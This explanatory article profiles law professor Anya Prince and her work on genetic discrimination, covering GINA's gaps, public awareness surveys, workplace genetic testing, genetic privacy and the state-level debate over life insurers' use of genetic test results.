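# Anya Prince: genetic discrimination, insurance law and proxy discrimination by algorithms

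## What career led Anya Prince to genetic discrimination and insurance law?

Anya Prince is a law professor at the University of Iowa who studies genetic privacy and genetic discrimination, especially in insurance. Genetic discrimination means treating people differently because of what their genes suggest about their future health, often before they have any symptoms. Much of Prince's work concerns a gap in US law. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) prohibits health insurers and employers from using people's genetic information against them, but it does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurers. Prince has studied how well people understand GINA and has urged legislators to restrict life insurers. Prince and Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota also wrote a 2020 article on algorithms that find substitutes for traits the law forbids using.

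### From Georgetown to a cancer helpline

Prince earned a bachelor's degree in political science from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2004, and a law degree and a Master of Public Policy from Georgetown University in 2010. Prince's interest in genetics began at Georgetown. Speaking to the University of Iowa (2024), Prince traced it to a required ethics course in the policy degree, which combined an existing interest in anti-discrimination and health policy with a fast-moving science. In an earlier interview with the University of Iowa (2017), Prince described taking a class in genetics and society "in law school" and doing everything possible since then to work in the field. The two accounts may describe the same course or different ones.

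Prince's first job, starting in August 2010, was a Skadden Fellowship at the Cancer Legal Resource Center in Los Angeles. NYU Law's *Avni Bhatia '10 selected as a 2010 Skadden Fellow* explains that the fellowship, funded by the law firm Skadden, Arps, pays new graduates a salary for two years while they pursue a public-interest project of their own design. Prince then stayed on as a staff attorney until November 2013.

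The centre opened in 1997 to help people with the legal consequences of a cancer diagnosis, and it runs a national telephone line. It is now called Cancer Justice and belongs to Public Counsel, a public-interest law firm. Its staff explain the law and refer callers elsewhere if they need someone to represent them in a lawsuit, according to OncoLink's *Resources for More Information*. Callers ask how much medical leave a patient can take, what a health plan covers, and what to do when an insurer denies a claim, according to Public Counsel's *Cancer Justice Handbook* (2026). While it ran the centre, the Disability Rights Legal Center warned that patients could survive treatment only to lose their homes, jobs or insurance.

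Figures from a different helpline, Triage Cancer, give a rough idea of the mix of problems callers have. *Nationwide Analysis of Legal Barriers to Cancer Care*, a 2025 study of 5,810 calls, found that the main problem was health insurance for 28.4% of callers, employment for 18.8%, disability insurance for 18.6%, and money or housing for 20.6%.

Most such callers already have cancer. Prince's clients also included people who feared genetic discrimination or said they had experienced it, and her work consisted of insurance appeals and education. The Cancer Legal Resource Center's leaflet *Genetic Discrimination* (2018) explains that this fear matters even where nobody has yet discriminated, because people who worry about how an employer or insurer will use their genetic information may keep information from their doctors or turn down early screening. Prince has returned to that concern in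 nearly everything she has written on insurance since.

### Research posts, grants and the chair at Iowa

In January 2014 Prince moved into research as a postdoctoral fellow at the Center for Genomics and Society at the University of North Carolina (UNC). Researchers there studied whether health services should screen healthy adults for preventable genetic conditions as a public health measure. A successful programme would give many healthy people genetic results that insurers might want to see.

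The grant that shaped the following years came in September 2015. It was a Pathway to Independence Award, or K99/R00, from the National Human Genome Research Institute, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The award pays for a period of supervised training and then for independent research once the holder has a faculty post. Prince's project dealt with life, long-term care and disability insurers, and in particular with actuarial justification: the rule that an insurer may use a trait if data show that it predicts risk. The reviewers' summary, which the National Human Genome Research Institute (2023) has published, sets out the plan. Prince would

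- compare the policies of four other countries, through documents and interviews with officials, insurers, academics and patient advocates;
- survey US state insurance commissioners on how they interpret and enforce their own actuarial laws, and analyse the statutes themselves;
- draw up policy options for the states and the federal government.

Prince already had legal training, and the award added practice in case studies and surveys, which helps to explain why a law professor's later publications include so many questionnaires. The reviewers considered Prince an exceptional candidate but found the plan a little thin in places. One noted that all the chosen countries were English-speaking and that Prince had no collaborators there to help find people to interview. The institute nonetheless lists the application among its models of good writing, in *Sample ELSI Applications and Summary Statements*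 (ELSI stands for the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics). Prince's advisers on the project included Angus Macdonald of Heriot-Watt University, whose models of insurance markets figure in the later dispute over life insurance.

Prince finished the international stage at UNC and continued the rest at Iowa, as Prince recounts in *Use of Genetic Information by Life, Long-term Care, and Disability Insurers*. In between, Prince was a visiting assistant professor at Indiana University's law school in Indianapolis from August 2016 to May 2017. Iowa hired Prince in August 2017 under its Genetics Cluster, a group of researchers from across the campus who work on some aspect of genetics. Prince has named the cluster as a main attraction of the university and has brought in its members as guest speakers for a course on genetics and the law. Prince also regularly teaches torts, health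 care law and insurance law.

Prince became a full professor in July 2022. That summer she and Jean Cadigan of UNC won a four-year NIH grant, worth $2.7 million according to the University of Iowa (2022), to study polygenic scores for behaviour and social traits. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate a person's tendency towards a disease or trait. In 2024 a smaller grant from the Greenwall Foundation, which supports work in bioethics, paid for a website that compares state genetic privacy laws. Prince built it with Natalie Ram, an expert on police access to genetic databanks, according to ASLME's *Genetic Privacy in the US*.

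Prince was a visiting professor of insurance law at Berkeley's law school in spring 2023. The University of Iowa College of Law's *Anya Prince* also lists a post as visiting scholar in the NIH's Department of Bioethics from 2023 to 2026. Prince now holds the David H. Vernon Professorship in Law, named for a former dean. Prince (2025) signed a November 2025 letter to state insurance legislators with an earlier title, Joseph F. Rosenfield Fellow, but the University of Iowa College of Law (2026) was using the new title by March 2026.

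### How insurers sort people

Insurance pools risk by using the premiums of the many people who never claim to cover the losses of the few who do. Where the premium depends on the individual, the insurer estimates each person's risk before selling a policy, a process called underwriting, and uses the estimate to decide whether to offer cover and at what price. A life insurer, for instance, asks applicants whether they smoke and charges smokers more because they are more likely to die while the policy runs. Prince (2018) recounts in *Insurance Risk Classification in an Era of Genomics* that insurers once relied on a few facts such as age, gender and occupation, and later added medical examinations and details of how people live. A genetic test result is another piece of information an insurer could use to estimate risk.

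The usual defence of underwriting is actuarial fairness, the principle that insurers should treat people according to their risk. By this standard, it is unfair to make nonsmokers subsidise smokers. Prince contrasts this with social fairness, which sees insurance as a form of solidarity and puts most weight on whether people can get it. Much of the argument about genetics is over which kind of fairness a given type of insurance should serve.

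Insurers also worry about adverse selection. People who know they are at high risk tend to buy more insurance, which can raise prices for everyone. For example, suppose 1,000 people each buy $100,000 of life cover for a year, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of dying. The insurer can expect to pay out $100,000, so it needs $100 from each customer (ignoring its own costs and profit). Now suppose ten of them learn from a genetic test that their chance is one in 100. Without telling the insurer, they each buy $1 million of cover instead, at the ordinary rate. Expected claims rise to $199,000, while premiums bring in only $109,000. To break even, the insurer would have to raise the price of $100,000 of cover from $100 to about $183. At that price some of the healthy customers may leave, which would push the price up again.

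The example is deliberately extreme. If the ten had bought the same cover as everyone else, the break-even price would have been $109. The size of the threat therefore depends heavily on how many people get bad news and what they do about it. Prince and the insurers disagree on these empirical questions.

### When sorting becomes discrimination

An insurer that charges smokers more is engaged in rational discrimination: it treats groups differently because of a real statistical difference in the outcome that matters to it. Charging more to a healthy person whose genetic variant brings a high risk of early cancer is rational in the same sense. Turning away someone who carries a variant that will never make them ill is not, because the insurer gains nothing from it except a lost customer. The word "rational" describes the statistics and settles nothing about whether the practice is just. Patients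 generally use "genetic discrimination" for any negative treatment on account of a person's genes, justified by data or not, as *Genetic discrimination and life insurance*, a systematic review, points out. (Prince's 2018 article attaches the phrase "rational discrimination" to a policy instead, under which insurers may use only those genetic tests that meet set standards of evidence.)

Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentionally treating someone worse because of a legally protected trait, as when an employer rejects an applicant for being a woman. Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected group, intended or not, from a rule that is neutral on its face. For example, a minimum height for new hires doesn't mention sex, but it excludes far more women than men. The article by Prince and Schwarcz (2020) starts from harms of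 this second type.

The two sets of terms overlap awkwardly. A life insurer that charges men more because men die younger is intentionally treating people differently by sex, and mortality tables support the higher price. Good statistics are a defence in much of insurance law but often not in civil rights law, since the point of protecting a trait may be to stop people from acting on it even when it predicts something.

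### What GINA covers

GINA takes the civil rights approach to genes, but only in two areas. Congress spent 13 years on the bill. The House passed it 414 to 1, the Senate passed it unanimously, and President George W. Bush signed it on May 21, 2008, according to *Medical genetics and genomic medicine in the United States of America*. Congress meant the law to prevent discrimination that people feared but few had documented, so that people would feel free to take genetic tests and join research, according to *The law of genetic privacy*. Most civil rights statutes, by contrast, respond to discrimination that is already widespread.

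The act's first part bars health insurers, including those that sell individual plans, group plans and Medigap policies, which supplement Medicare, from using genetic information to deny coverage or set premiums, or treating it as a pre-existing condition. The second part bars private employers with 15 or more employees, state and local governments, employment agencies and labor organizations from using genetic information in hiring, firing, pay or other conditions of work. Pamela Fink brought one of the early claims in 2010, alleging that a Connecticut energy company had fired her because she carried genes that predispose her to cancer, as Cohen (2012) reported in *Can You Be Fired for Your Genes?*.

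Both groups also face limits on collecting the information. An employer may not request, require or buy it, with some exceptions. One, known as the "water cooler" exception, covers a manager who overhears an employee talking about a relative's illness, and another covers voluntary wellness programmes.

Prince explains in *Current legal protections and gaps in genetic antidiscrimination law* that "genetic information" covers the test results of a person and their family, the family's medical history, the use of genetic services such as counselling, and participation in genetic research. So if a woman's mother and aunt had breast cancer, her health insurer is not allowed to use that history against her, even if she has never taken a genetic test.

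It does not include a disease that the person already has, which the law calls "manifested". According to *Polygenic disease risk scoring and genetic non-discrimination*, a disease is manifested once a suitably trained health professional has diagnosed it or reasonably could, unless the diagnosis is based mainly on genetic information. If the same woman develops breast cancer, GINA does not protect her from discrimination based on the cancer, but other laws may. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars health insurers from refusing people with pre-existing conditions, and the Americans with Disabilities Act often protects workers with cancer. The boundary is less obvious for conditions that develop slowly, and Prince wrote about it early, in a 2012 article with Benjamin Berkman, *When Does an Illness Begin*.

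The act does not cover employers with fewer than 15 workers or the health programmes for the military, veterans and federal employees, although these programmes have their own protections. It also omits life, disability and long-term care insurance, the gap Prince has worked on most. Applicants for these policies have to rely on state law, which varies. In a state that has set no limits, a life insurer may ask a healthy applicant for a genetic test result that a health insurer is forbidden to request, and may refuse a policy because of it.

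## What has Prince found about how well US law protects genetic information?

Prince thinks the law protects genetic information poorly. GINA omits life insurance, and even in health insurance and employment, its protection weakens once a disease appears. Many people have never heard of the act, and it doesn't settle who else may collect, keep and sell genetic data.

### Where a risk becomes a disease

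Congress wrote GINA to protect people until a disease manifests, but didn't define when that happens. In *When Does an Illness Begin* (2012), Prince and Benjamin Berkman called this the most notable of the act's unresolved issues. Their example, given in a note, is that GINA protects a person's family history of heart disease but not the same person's current high blood pressure. But high blood pressure can be a step towards the heart disease that the family history predicted.

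Prince and Berkman looked for guidance in other federal laws and found two that use the idea of manifestation without defining it, one on veterans' compensation and one on vaccine injuries. The veterans' law refers to a disease "manifest to a degree of 10 percent", but they found no explanation in the statute of what that means.

Under federal rules, whether a disease has manifested depends on diagnosis. That works for a tumour that a pathologist can see under a microscope, but less well for hemochromatosis, a genetic disease in which iron builds up in the body and can eventually damage the organs. Suppose a man carries the variants responsible and a blood test shows somewhat too much iron, but he feels well and his organs are healthy. One doctor might diagnose the disease now, while another might call it a risk to watch. Although his health is the same either way, the disease has legally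 manifested if a diagnosis rests mainly on his iron level, but not if it rests mainly on the gene test.

The consequences are most serious at work, where an employee may need help before becoming very ill. In *Polygenic disease risk scoring and genetic non-discrimination*, Jin Park, Susannah Baruch and Glenn Cohen describe a hypothetical employee, Charlie, who is 30, works in a chemical factory and has recently been slightly short of breath. A polygenic score puts him at high risk of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. He shows his employer the score and asks for less contact with irritant chemicals.

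If the employer refuses, GINA doesn't help Charlie, because it never requires employers to adjust working conditions. If the employer fires him and blames poor performance, GINA helps only if he can convince a court that the real reason was the future risk in his score. A court might also decide that his disease, though mild, has already manifested, and GINA does not protect him from discrimination based on his symptoms.

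The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) does require employers to make adjustments, but only for people whose impairment substantially limits a major life activity, and Charlie's breathlessness probably doesn't. He could still argue that his employer fired him because it regarded him as disabled. But several federal appeals courts have held that the ADA does not cover an employer's belief that someone will become ill later, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

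So Charlie may be too ill to qualify for protection under GINA but not ill enough to qualify under the ADA. Green, Lautenbach and McGuire (2015) described the same gap in *GINA, Genetic Discrimination, and Genomic Medicine* and pointed out that the Affordable Care Act had closed it for health insurance but not for employment.

### What people know about GINA

Congress also meant GINA to reassure people, but it can hardly reassure those who don't know it exists. Prince co-wrote two surveys on public awareness of the act in 2021. One of them, *The persistent lack of knowledge and misunderstanding of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act* (Lenartz, Scherer and colleagues, 2021), concluded that 13 years after the act passed, the public was still concerned about genetic discrimination and still lacked awareness and understanding of the act's scope.

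In an earlier survey by other researchers, Green and colleagues questioned 1,479 people in the United States in June 2014 through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon marketplace where people answer surveys for small payments. They found that 79% were unfamiliar with GINA. Of those who claimed to know it, 44% knew that it covers health insurance and 31% that it covers employment, while 23% wrongly believed that it covers life, disability and long-term care insurance. About 9% of the whole sample therefore both claimed to know the act and knew that it applies to health insurance. Paid online respondents are not a random sample of the country, but this figure is low enough that a moderate bias would not change the overall finding much.

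More surprisingly, 30% of the respondents said they were more concerned about discrimination after reading a description of GINA, so teaching people about the law does not reliably reassure them. The description may have alerted them to a danger they had never considered, or to the gaps in the law.

Ignorance of the act may also help explain why workers seldom invoke it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles such complaints, estimated that it received 333 charges under GINA in fiscal year 2013, compared with more than 90,000 on other grounds, according to Green and colleagues. These figures don't show whether genetic discrimination by employers is rare or just rarely reported. Workers who have never heard of GINA are unlikely to complain under it, and rejected applicants may never learn why they were turned down.

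### Genetic tests offered at work

Knowledge of the law matters more when an employer offers the test. Some US companies now include voluntary genetic testing in their wellness programmes, usually for risks such as hereditary cancer and heart disease or for how a person will respond to medicines. Employers hope to save on health care by finding risks early. Critics worry that employers will see the results.

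Prince belonged to a team that surveyed 2,000 US employees about workplace genetic testing in February and March 2022. Blasco, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Views and experiences regarding workplace genetic testing*, report that 20% said their employer offered it. Of those 400 people, 60% had taken a test and only 4.5% ruled it out. Among the other 1,600, 54% said they would probably or definitely be interested.

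The respondents wanted safeguards, though. The team asked how important various features of a testing programme were, and these are the shares who answered "very" or "extremely":

| Feature of the programme | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Results will not affect health insurance | 83% |
| No cost to the employee | 81% |
| No sharing of data without consent, even with names removed | 80% |
| Results will not reach supervisors or co-workers | 79% |
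| Information about laws against genetic discrimination | 75% |

GINA already provides most of the assurance at the top of the list. An employer could therefore offer some reassurance just by explaining the law accurately, as long as it did not imply that the law also covers life insurers.

Among the people whose employers offered a test, 59% rated the possible effect on their insurance as a very or extremely important reason not to take one, and 60% said the same of the possible effect on their job. Yet most of this group took the test, and the group attached more importance to the benefits than other respondents did. People can evidently take the risk of discrimination seriously and still decide that the test is worth it, so we can't infer how many will refuse from the share who express concern.

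Blasco and colleagues say their figure for how many employers offer tests is probably too high, because earlier research had found few that do and some respondents may have misunderstood the question. They also note that the introduction to the questions did not mention any risks of testing, which may have made people more favourable to it, and that the sample had too many college graduates. They warn that people who express interest in a hypothetical test often do not take a real one. Presumably, people who tell a researcher that they would refuse a test may also act differently when offered one.

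### How much a consent form should say

Decisions about genetic testing usually begin with a consent form, and its writer has to decide how much to say about discrimination. Leaving out insurance conceals a risk that many people care about, but listing every gap in GINA may scare off someone who would have benefited from testing and was never going to apply for life insurance. *The Goldilocks Conundrum* (2022), which Prince wrote with three co-authors, is about this problem.

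Blasco and colleagues cite earlier work by Prince and others as showing that both what a consent form says about GINA's gaps and how much it says affect people's willingness to join a hypothetical study. MedSeq was a real trial that sequenced participants' whole genomes and stored the results in their medical records. A quarter of those who declined to join gave fear of insurance discrimination as their main reason, after staff had specifically explained GINA to them. Green and colleagues could not tell whether GINA had failed to reassure people or informed consent was working as it should. The refusals might have come from exaggerated fear or from a sound understanding of what the law leaves out.

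Even a correct explanation of GINA can mislead people. *Improving Translation and Cultural Appropriateness of Spanish‐Language Consent Materials for Biobanks* reports how participants reacted to consent forms for a biobank, a store of samples and health data for research. Many found the passage on GINA confusing, whether they had read a traditional form or a simplified one. Some could not see what life insurance had to do with the project. Others, mostly readers of the traditional form, thought that it contradicted itself; one participant said, "it says we will protect you, but later it says that we won't". The form first promised not to share their information with insurers, then warned that GINA would not stop life insurers from discriminating.

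Both statements can be true. The promise is about what the biobank will do with the data, and the warning is about what a life insurer may do if it learns a result another way, such as by asking the applicant. A sentence explaining this would probably help more than a longer list of exceptions. Simplifying the form seems to have helped with the apparent contradiction but not with the more basic question of why insurance came up.

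### Who may hold and pass on the data

In an interview for the Genetic Frontiers podcast episode *Privacy, Discrimination & Your Genetic Data*, Prince said that the law "is not very good at protecting health privacy". Prince's main complaint there was that the law treats genetic data differently in medical care, in research and in commerce. A hospital that finds a cancer variant has to follow HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, but a company that finds the same variant in a saliva sample sent by post does not. Patients have no easy way to see which rules apply to them.

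Prince thinks Americans still care about privacy. People post revealing health information on social media, but they are often surprised and uncomfortable to learn that a biobank holds their samples or that someone has commercialised their genetic information. Prince thinks they are willing to share when they trust the recipient or know how it might use the data.

Some scholars would rather protect all personal data well than single out genetic or health data for special treatment. Prince replies that health and genetic data deserve extra care because they are so valuable to hackers and to advertisers, who might sell healthier food or insulin pumps to someone predisposed to diabetes. This argument supports protecting health data in general more than it supports a separate law on genes, since a medical record that mentions diabetes is at least as useful to the same advertiser. *Ethical, Legal,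 and Social Implications of Gene‐Environment Interaction Research* argues for general privacy laws beyond HIPAA because studies combining genetic with environmental data widen the range of information that someone could misuse.

The bankruptcy of 23andMe in 2025 showed how much the protection of genetic data can depend on who owns it. The company sold home DNA tests and held the genetic data of some 15 million customers, which was up for sale along with the business. The winning bidder was TTAM, a nonprofit belonging to one of 23andMe's founders, which promised to keep the same services and employees. Hanson (2025) reported in *UI law professor calls for new privacy protections for genetic data* that Prince told Radio Iowa the data seemed to have stayed secure. But Prince added that it might have gone to a life insurer, the police or a foreign country, and that US law does not fully protect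 against any of these.

Prince thinks the underlying problem is that the law requires such companies only to say what they will do, in privacy policies "that we know nobody reads anyway", and not to be good stewards of the data. That is a little too sweeping for some states. California, for example, requires a consumer DNA company to get express consent before it transfers a customer's genetic data to a third party. State acts of this kind have not satisfied Prince, who published a 2023 article in *JAMA* on the "drawbacks and limitations" of the Genetic Information Privacy Act. Hanson reports that Prince wants new state or federal legislation.

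### Scores for social traits

Genetic data can also acquire new uses long after a company or laboratory collects it. Researchers now calculate polygenic scores for outcomes such as years of education, and an employer might want to look at such a score when hiring. In *The Legal Uncertainties of Sociogenomic Polygenic Scores* (2024), Prince and Shawneequa Callier, a colleague on the NIH project about social traits, asked whether existing law covers such uses.

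The law is easier to apply to scores for disease. Park, Baruch and Cohen argue in *Polygenic disease risk scoring and genetic non-discrimination* that GINA clearly forbids an employer or health insurer from discriminating on the basis of a disease score calculated from genetic information alone. They think it should also apply when the calculation includes a few other facts that aren't genetic information by themselves, such as age and sex, because otherwise an employer could avoid the act by adding age to the formula.

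A score for education raises a different problem because it does not predict illness. GINA's definition includes information about a person's "genetic tests", which on a plain reading covers a score calculated from someone's DNA, whatever it predicts. But Park, Baruch and Cohen also quote an interpretation under which genetic information must "be predictive or communicate actual medical risk". A court that emphasized medical risk could exclude scores for social traits.

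At least one court has read GINA broadly. In *Lowe v. Atlas* (2015), a federal judge in Georgia applied it to a company that had taken cheek swabs from two workers to find out who was leaving faeces in its warehouse. The judge held that GINA applied even though the swabs revealed nothing about the men's health. By the same reasoning, it would stop an employer from using a genetic score for education.

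Even that reading would protect people only from employers and health insurers. A private school, a lender or a dating service could ask people for their scores without breaching GINA. The act does not regulate prospective parents either. Prince has also co-written a commentary on prenatal testing for social traits.

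## Should life insurers be allowed to use genetic information?

Prince wants the law to stop life insurers from using genetic information, or at least to limit its use to very large policies. US life insurers want to keep using the genetic test results they find in applicants' medical records. The two sides also disagree about why GINA left out life insurance. Lisa Schlager of FORCE, a nonprofit for people at risk of hereditary cancer, says that supporters originally wanted the act to cover it but gave that up because insurers objected. Jill Rickard of the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), the industry's trade association, says that Congress left it out because life insurance works differently from health insurance. Both spoke in February 2026 to the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an organisation of state legislators that writes model laws, according to its *Life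 Insurance & Financial Planning Committee Interim Committee Meeting Draft Minutes* (2026).

### The insurers' case

A health insurer can change its prices every year, but a life insurer sets the price once, for a policy that may run for 50 years, and cannot raise it if the customer turns out to be a worse risk than expected. The industry therefore wants what it calls information symmetry, which means that the insurer should know as much about the applicant's health as the applicant does when they agree on a price. Otherwise, insurers argue, adverse selection will raise prices for everybody else.

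In a letter to NCOIL, Rickard (2026) adds that genetic information is "not fundamentally different from other health data", such as blood pressure. The comparison has some merit, since people with high blood pressure may pay more because of a risk they did nothing to cause, and it isn't obvious why people with a dangerous gene variant should be exempt. Senator George Lang of Ohio, who sided with the insurers, has stage four colon cancer and Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that makes this cancer more likely. He told the February meeting that insurers have a right to know as much as possible before they take on "a risk such as me".

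Insurers say they weigh a test result alongside the rest of the medical record. According to Rickard, monitoring or treatment counts in an applicant's favour, and a test can lower the price for someone who did not inherit a relative's variant. Schlager agreed that a negative result should lower the price, but cited a man from a family with a known colorectal cancer mutation. An insurer turned him down because of his family history, even though he had tested negative.

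Patient groups also point out that life insurers managed well when there were no genetic tests. Rickard replies that applicants had no results then either. That seems right, since a ban would create an imbalance of information that did not exist before. But how much harm the imbalance does depends on how people behave, and much of Prince's case is about that.

### Prince's argument since 2018

In *Insurance Risk Classification in an Era of Genomics*, the 2018 article on "rational discrimination" policies, Prince discussed an arms race in which insurers keep finding new ways to divide people by risk. A company that can identify the lowest-risk customers can undercut its rivals, which must then sort people as finely or be left with the costlier ones. So if one insurer uses genetic data well, it could push the others to follow.

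Prince raised a different problem that April at an insurance conference in Des Moines, as Carrier Management reported. Researchers learn that a variant causes a disease before they learn how to prevent the disease. Prince said that people who take a test and then take preventive measures generally have a lower risk of disease than the population at large. An insurer that relies on older data about carriers may therefore overcharge people who acted on their results. Prince also thought that whole-genome sequencing would seldom find anything of interest to an underwriter, because few variants make a disease likely.

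Rickard says that a customer who later gets good news from a test can apply for a new policy. Prince told the February meeting that this may come too late, since someone who reapplies after 20 years will be older and may have developed another illness.

In a November 12, 2025 letter to NCOIL about a draft model law, Prince (2025) called a ban a reasonable option and the best way to address public fear. The argument depends mainly on the empirical claims that bans have caused little adverse selection and that fear of insurers keeps some people from getting tested or taking part in research.

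### How much adverse selection to expect

Actuaries have tried to model what would happen if life insurers lost access to genetic results. Prince writes that the predicted premium increases range from a fraction of 1% to 12%, citing a 2011 paper by F. Yu and Angus Macdonald, who later advised on Prince's NIH project, and a 2014 report by Ron Howard for the Canadian Institute of Actuaries.

The 12% figure depends on a strong assumption about how much cover people would buy after a positive result. Prince, citing a 2018 Society of Actuaries report by M. Lombardo, says the model assumed that 75% of them would take out policies ten times the average size. The break-even price is very sensitive to this assumption. In the earlier example of 1,000 customers, it reached $183 only because all ten high-risk people bought ten times the usual cover. If just one of them had done so, it would have been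 about $117.

Prince argues that neither the evidence nor how life insurance works in practice supports such a high assumption. Even at the ordinary rate, a policy ten times as large costs ten times as much, and not everyone with a worrying test result can afford that. Schlager's impression is that most people want enough to pay off the mortgage and look after their families.

*Anti-selection & Genetic Testing in Insurance*, a 2022 research review by Dexter Golinghorst, Prince and others, found "no widespread agreement" on how genetic tests affect what insurance people buy. The studies that found an effect had small samples and concentrated on diseases that most people with the gene variant develop and can do little to prevent.

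Prince concludes that a ban carries a low risk of widespread adverse selection. The review supports that for genetic results in general, and it makes the 12% model look like a worst case. But small studies can easily miss an effect, and a genetic result is most useful to a life insurer when carriers can't prevent the disease. A ban might well cause real losses on a few such diseases, though the average customer would hardly notice if those diseases are rare enough.

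### Experience in Britain, Canada and Florida

The United Kingdom has restricted life insurers' use of genetic information for more than 25 years, and Prince reports no evidence that the market has become unstable. Under the arrangement Prince described in 2018, British insurers had voluntarily agreed not to use genetic tests for life policies of £500,000 or less, while an independent body oversaw their use for larger ones. Anyone planning to exploit a secret test result would want a very large policy, and insurers could still ask about genetic tests for those policies. The British experience is therefore good evidence for a monetary threshold but weaker evidence for a complete ban.

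Canada's law, passed in 2017, bars life insurers from considering genetic information, including the results of tests that doctors use to diagnose an existing illness. Prince sees no sign of trouble there either, though problems have had much less time to appear.

Rickard told NCOIL that neither country is comparable with the United States because people in both countries have to buy a minimum amount of life insurance, which would keep healthy customers in the pool. Rickard named no law that requires this, and life insurance is not compulsory in either.

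The closest comparison is Florida, whose legislature in 2020 became the first in the country to bar life insurers from using genetic information in underwriting. Prince says the ban has had no visible effect on premiums, and Schlager told NCOIL that Florida premiums had risen more slowly than average. ACLI replies that five years is too short to judge, because a life insurer may not pay a claim for decades.

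The industry is right about claims, but insurers set premiums in advance, based on the claims they expect. A company that foresaw heavy adverse selection in Florida would have had reason to raise its prices there at once, or to report a surge of applications for large policies. Stable premiums suggest that insurers don't expect a disaster, although a company that charges the same prices in many states could spread a loss in Florida too thinly for anyone to notice.

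### People who stay away from tests

Prince contrasts these uncertain costs with evidence that fear of discrimination already does harm. In one large multi-site genomics study, 13% of people who declined to take part cited concerns about discrimination. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1798* (2026) reports that the ALS Association, which represents people with the fatal nerve disease ALS, gives a figure of 28% for another study.

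Rickard cites a 2023 survey in which fewer than 0.1% of respondents mentioned, without prompting, that concerns about life insurance made them reluctant to take tests their doctors recommended. This isn't directly comparable with the 13%, which is a share of people who had already refused. If a study invited 1,000 people and 300 declined, 13% of those who declined would be 39 people, or about 4% of those invited. The 0.1% is a share of everyone surveyed, many of whom may never have had a doctor suggest a genetic test, and unprompted answers capture only what comes to mind first.

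So fear of discrimination deters some people from genetic testing, probably a small minority of those who could take a test. That still matters if some of them would have caught a cancer early. It's harder to know how many a ban would persuade to take a test, since they would have to hear of it and believe it. In Green and colleagues' survey, 30% of respondents became more worried after reading about GINA, so learning about a ban may not reassure people.

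### Different rules in different states

To find out how far state laws fill the gap in GINA, Prince and 20 law students surveyed all 50 states in 2018, and Anderson, Lewis and Prince (2021), in *The Problems with Patchwork*, published the results after checking and updating them. Half of the states had no specific rule on genetic information in life, disability or long-term care insurance. The others had used these approaches, sometimes more than one at once:

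| Approach | Life | Disability | Long-term care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer needs informed consent | 11 states | 10 | 7 |
| Ban on use | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ban on using one particular test | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Use only with actuarial justification | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Other rules | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Any explicit rule | 21 | 18 | 14 |

Florida is the only state listed as banning life insurers from using genetic information. The bill passed by 152 votes to 4 and makes an exception for genetic information that formed part of a diagnosis. In other states, protection can depend on the type of insurance. Colorado, for example, forbids insurers to deny group disability or long-term care cover on the basis of genetic tests, according to *Genetic Testing for Insurance Coverage*, a chart from the state regulators' association, NAIC.

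State laws differ, so relatives with the same genetic variant may have different protections. If two sisters inherit a variant and one lives in Florida, a life insurer cannot legally hold it against her, but can refuse to cover her sister because of it in a state without a rule. Someone who moves may not know which law applies. Consent forms for testing seldom help, because they usually mention the gap in GINA without explaining how state law addresses it. Anderson and colleagues add that the variation also causes problems for insurers, because it makes it hard to estimate what any one rule costs them.

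Prince built a website with Natalie Ram of the University of Maryland, partly in response to this confusion. One of its two maps tracks state laws on life, disability and long-term care insurers, and the other tracks police access to consumers' genetic data. The site also compares the wording of statutes to show which features protect people well, and its makers plan to update it every year, according to ASLME.

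### How the wording decides who is protected

The October 2025 draft of NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Life Insurers’ Use of Genetic Information* would stop a life insurer from cancelling someone's cover "based solely on" genetic information. Prince calls this provision the crux of the act but says it leaves existing practice unchanged.

The draft forbids insurers to cancel policies, which the industry says it doesn't do anyway. It doesn't stop them from refusing an application or charging more. Life insurers don't reassess people after selling them a policy, and Eric DuPont, speaking for ACLI, could not think of a way a genetic test would affect an existing customer's cover.

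The word "solely" weakens the rule further, because an insurer that considers a genetic variant together with blood pressure and family history has not acted solely on the variant. Insurers insist that they never base a decision on a single fact. Prince prefers wording from Alex Meixner of the ALS Association, which would bar insurers from denying, cancelling or limiting cover, or varying the premium, because of genetic information "in whole or in part".

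The draft also requires written consent before an insurer looks at genetic data. Prince objects that this gives applicants little control, because a company will not consider anyone who refuses. The draft bars insurers from requiring a genetic test but preserves their access to results already in the medical record.

Suppose a healthy woman's medical records show that she has a BRCA1 variant, which greatly raises the risk of breast cancer. When she applies for life insurance, the October draft does not prohibit the company from requiring her to release those records, reading the result and turning her down because of it.

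Finally, the draft defines genetic information as results linked to a disease or to a higher risk of one. Prince points out that this excludes variants that protect against disease, and polygenic scores for traits such as smoking or risk tolerance, which a life insurer might find useful. If insurers give discounts to people with protective variants, everyone else pays relatively more. Prince recommends GINA's definition of a genetic test, which covers any analysis that detects genotypes or mutations, whatever they predict.

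### Bans, thresholds and actuarial justification

Florida's ban is the simplest rule for an applicant to understand. Insurers there may not ask for genetic information, or use it to refuse cover or set the price even if an applicant volunteers it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *State genetic information bans not necessary, life insurance lobbyists say*. Insurers bear the cost of any adverse selection that results.

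A monetary threshold removes most of that risk. Insurers could use genetic information only for policies above a set value, so someone with a bad test result could buy ordinary cover for a family but not a very large policy without disclosing the result. Prince offers this as a compromise that would meet many of the public's concerns. The threshold would have to apply to the combined value of a person's policies, or a buyer could take out several just below it.

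California legislators considered a version of this in April 2026. Their bill would let insurers use genetic information only for policies worth more than $1.5 million, and only if it was already in the medical record and did not come from a home DNA test. The state's insurance commissioner sponsored the bill and the Assembly's insurance committee passed it 11 to 5, but life insurers' associations opposed it. The industry evidently does not find a threshold acceptable as a compromise, at least at that level.

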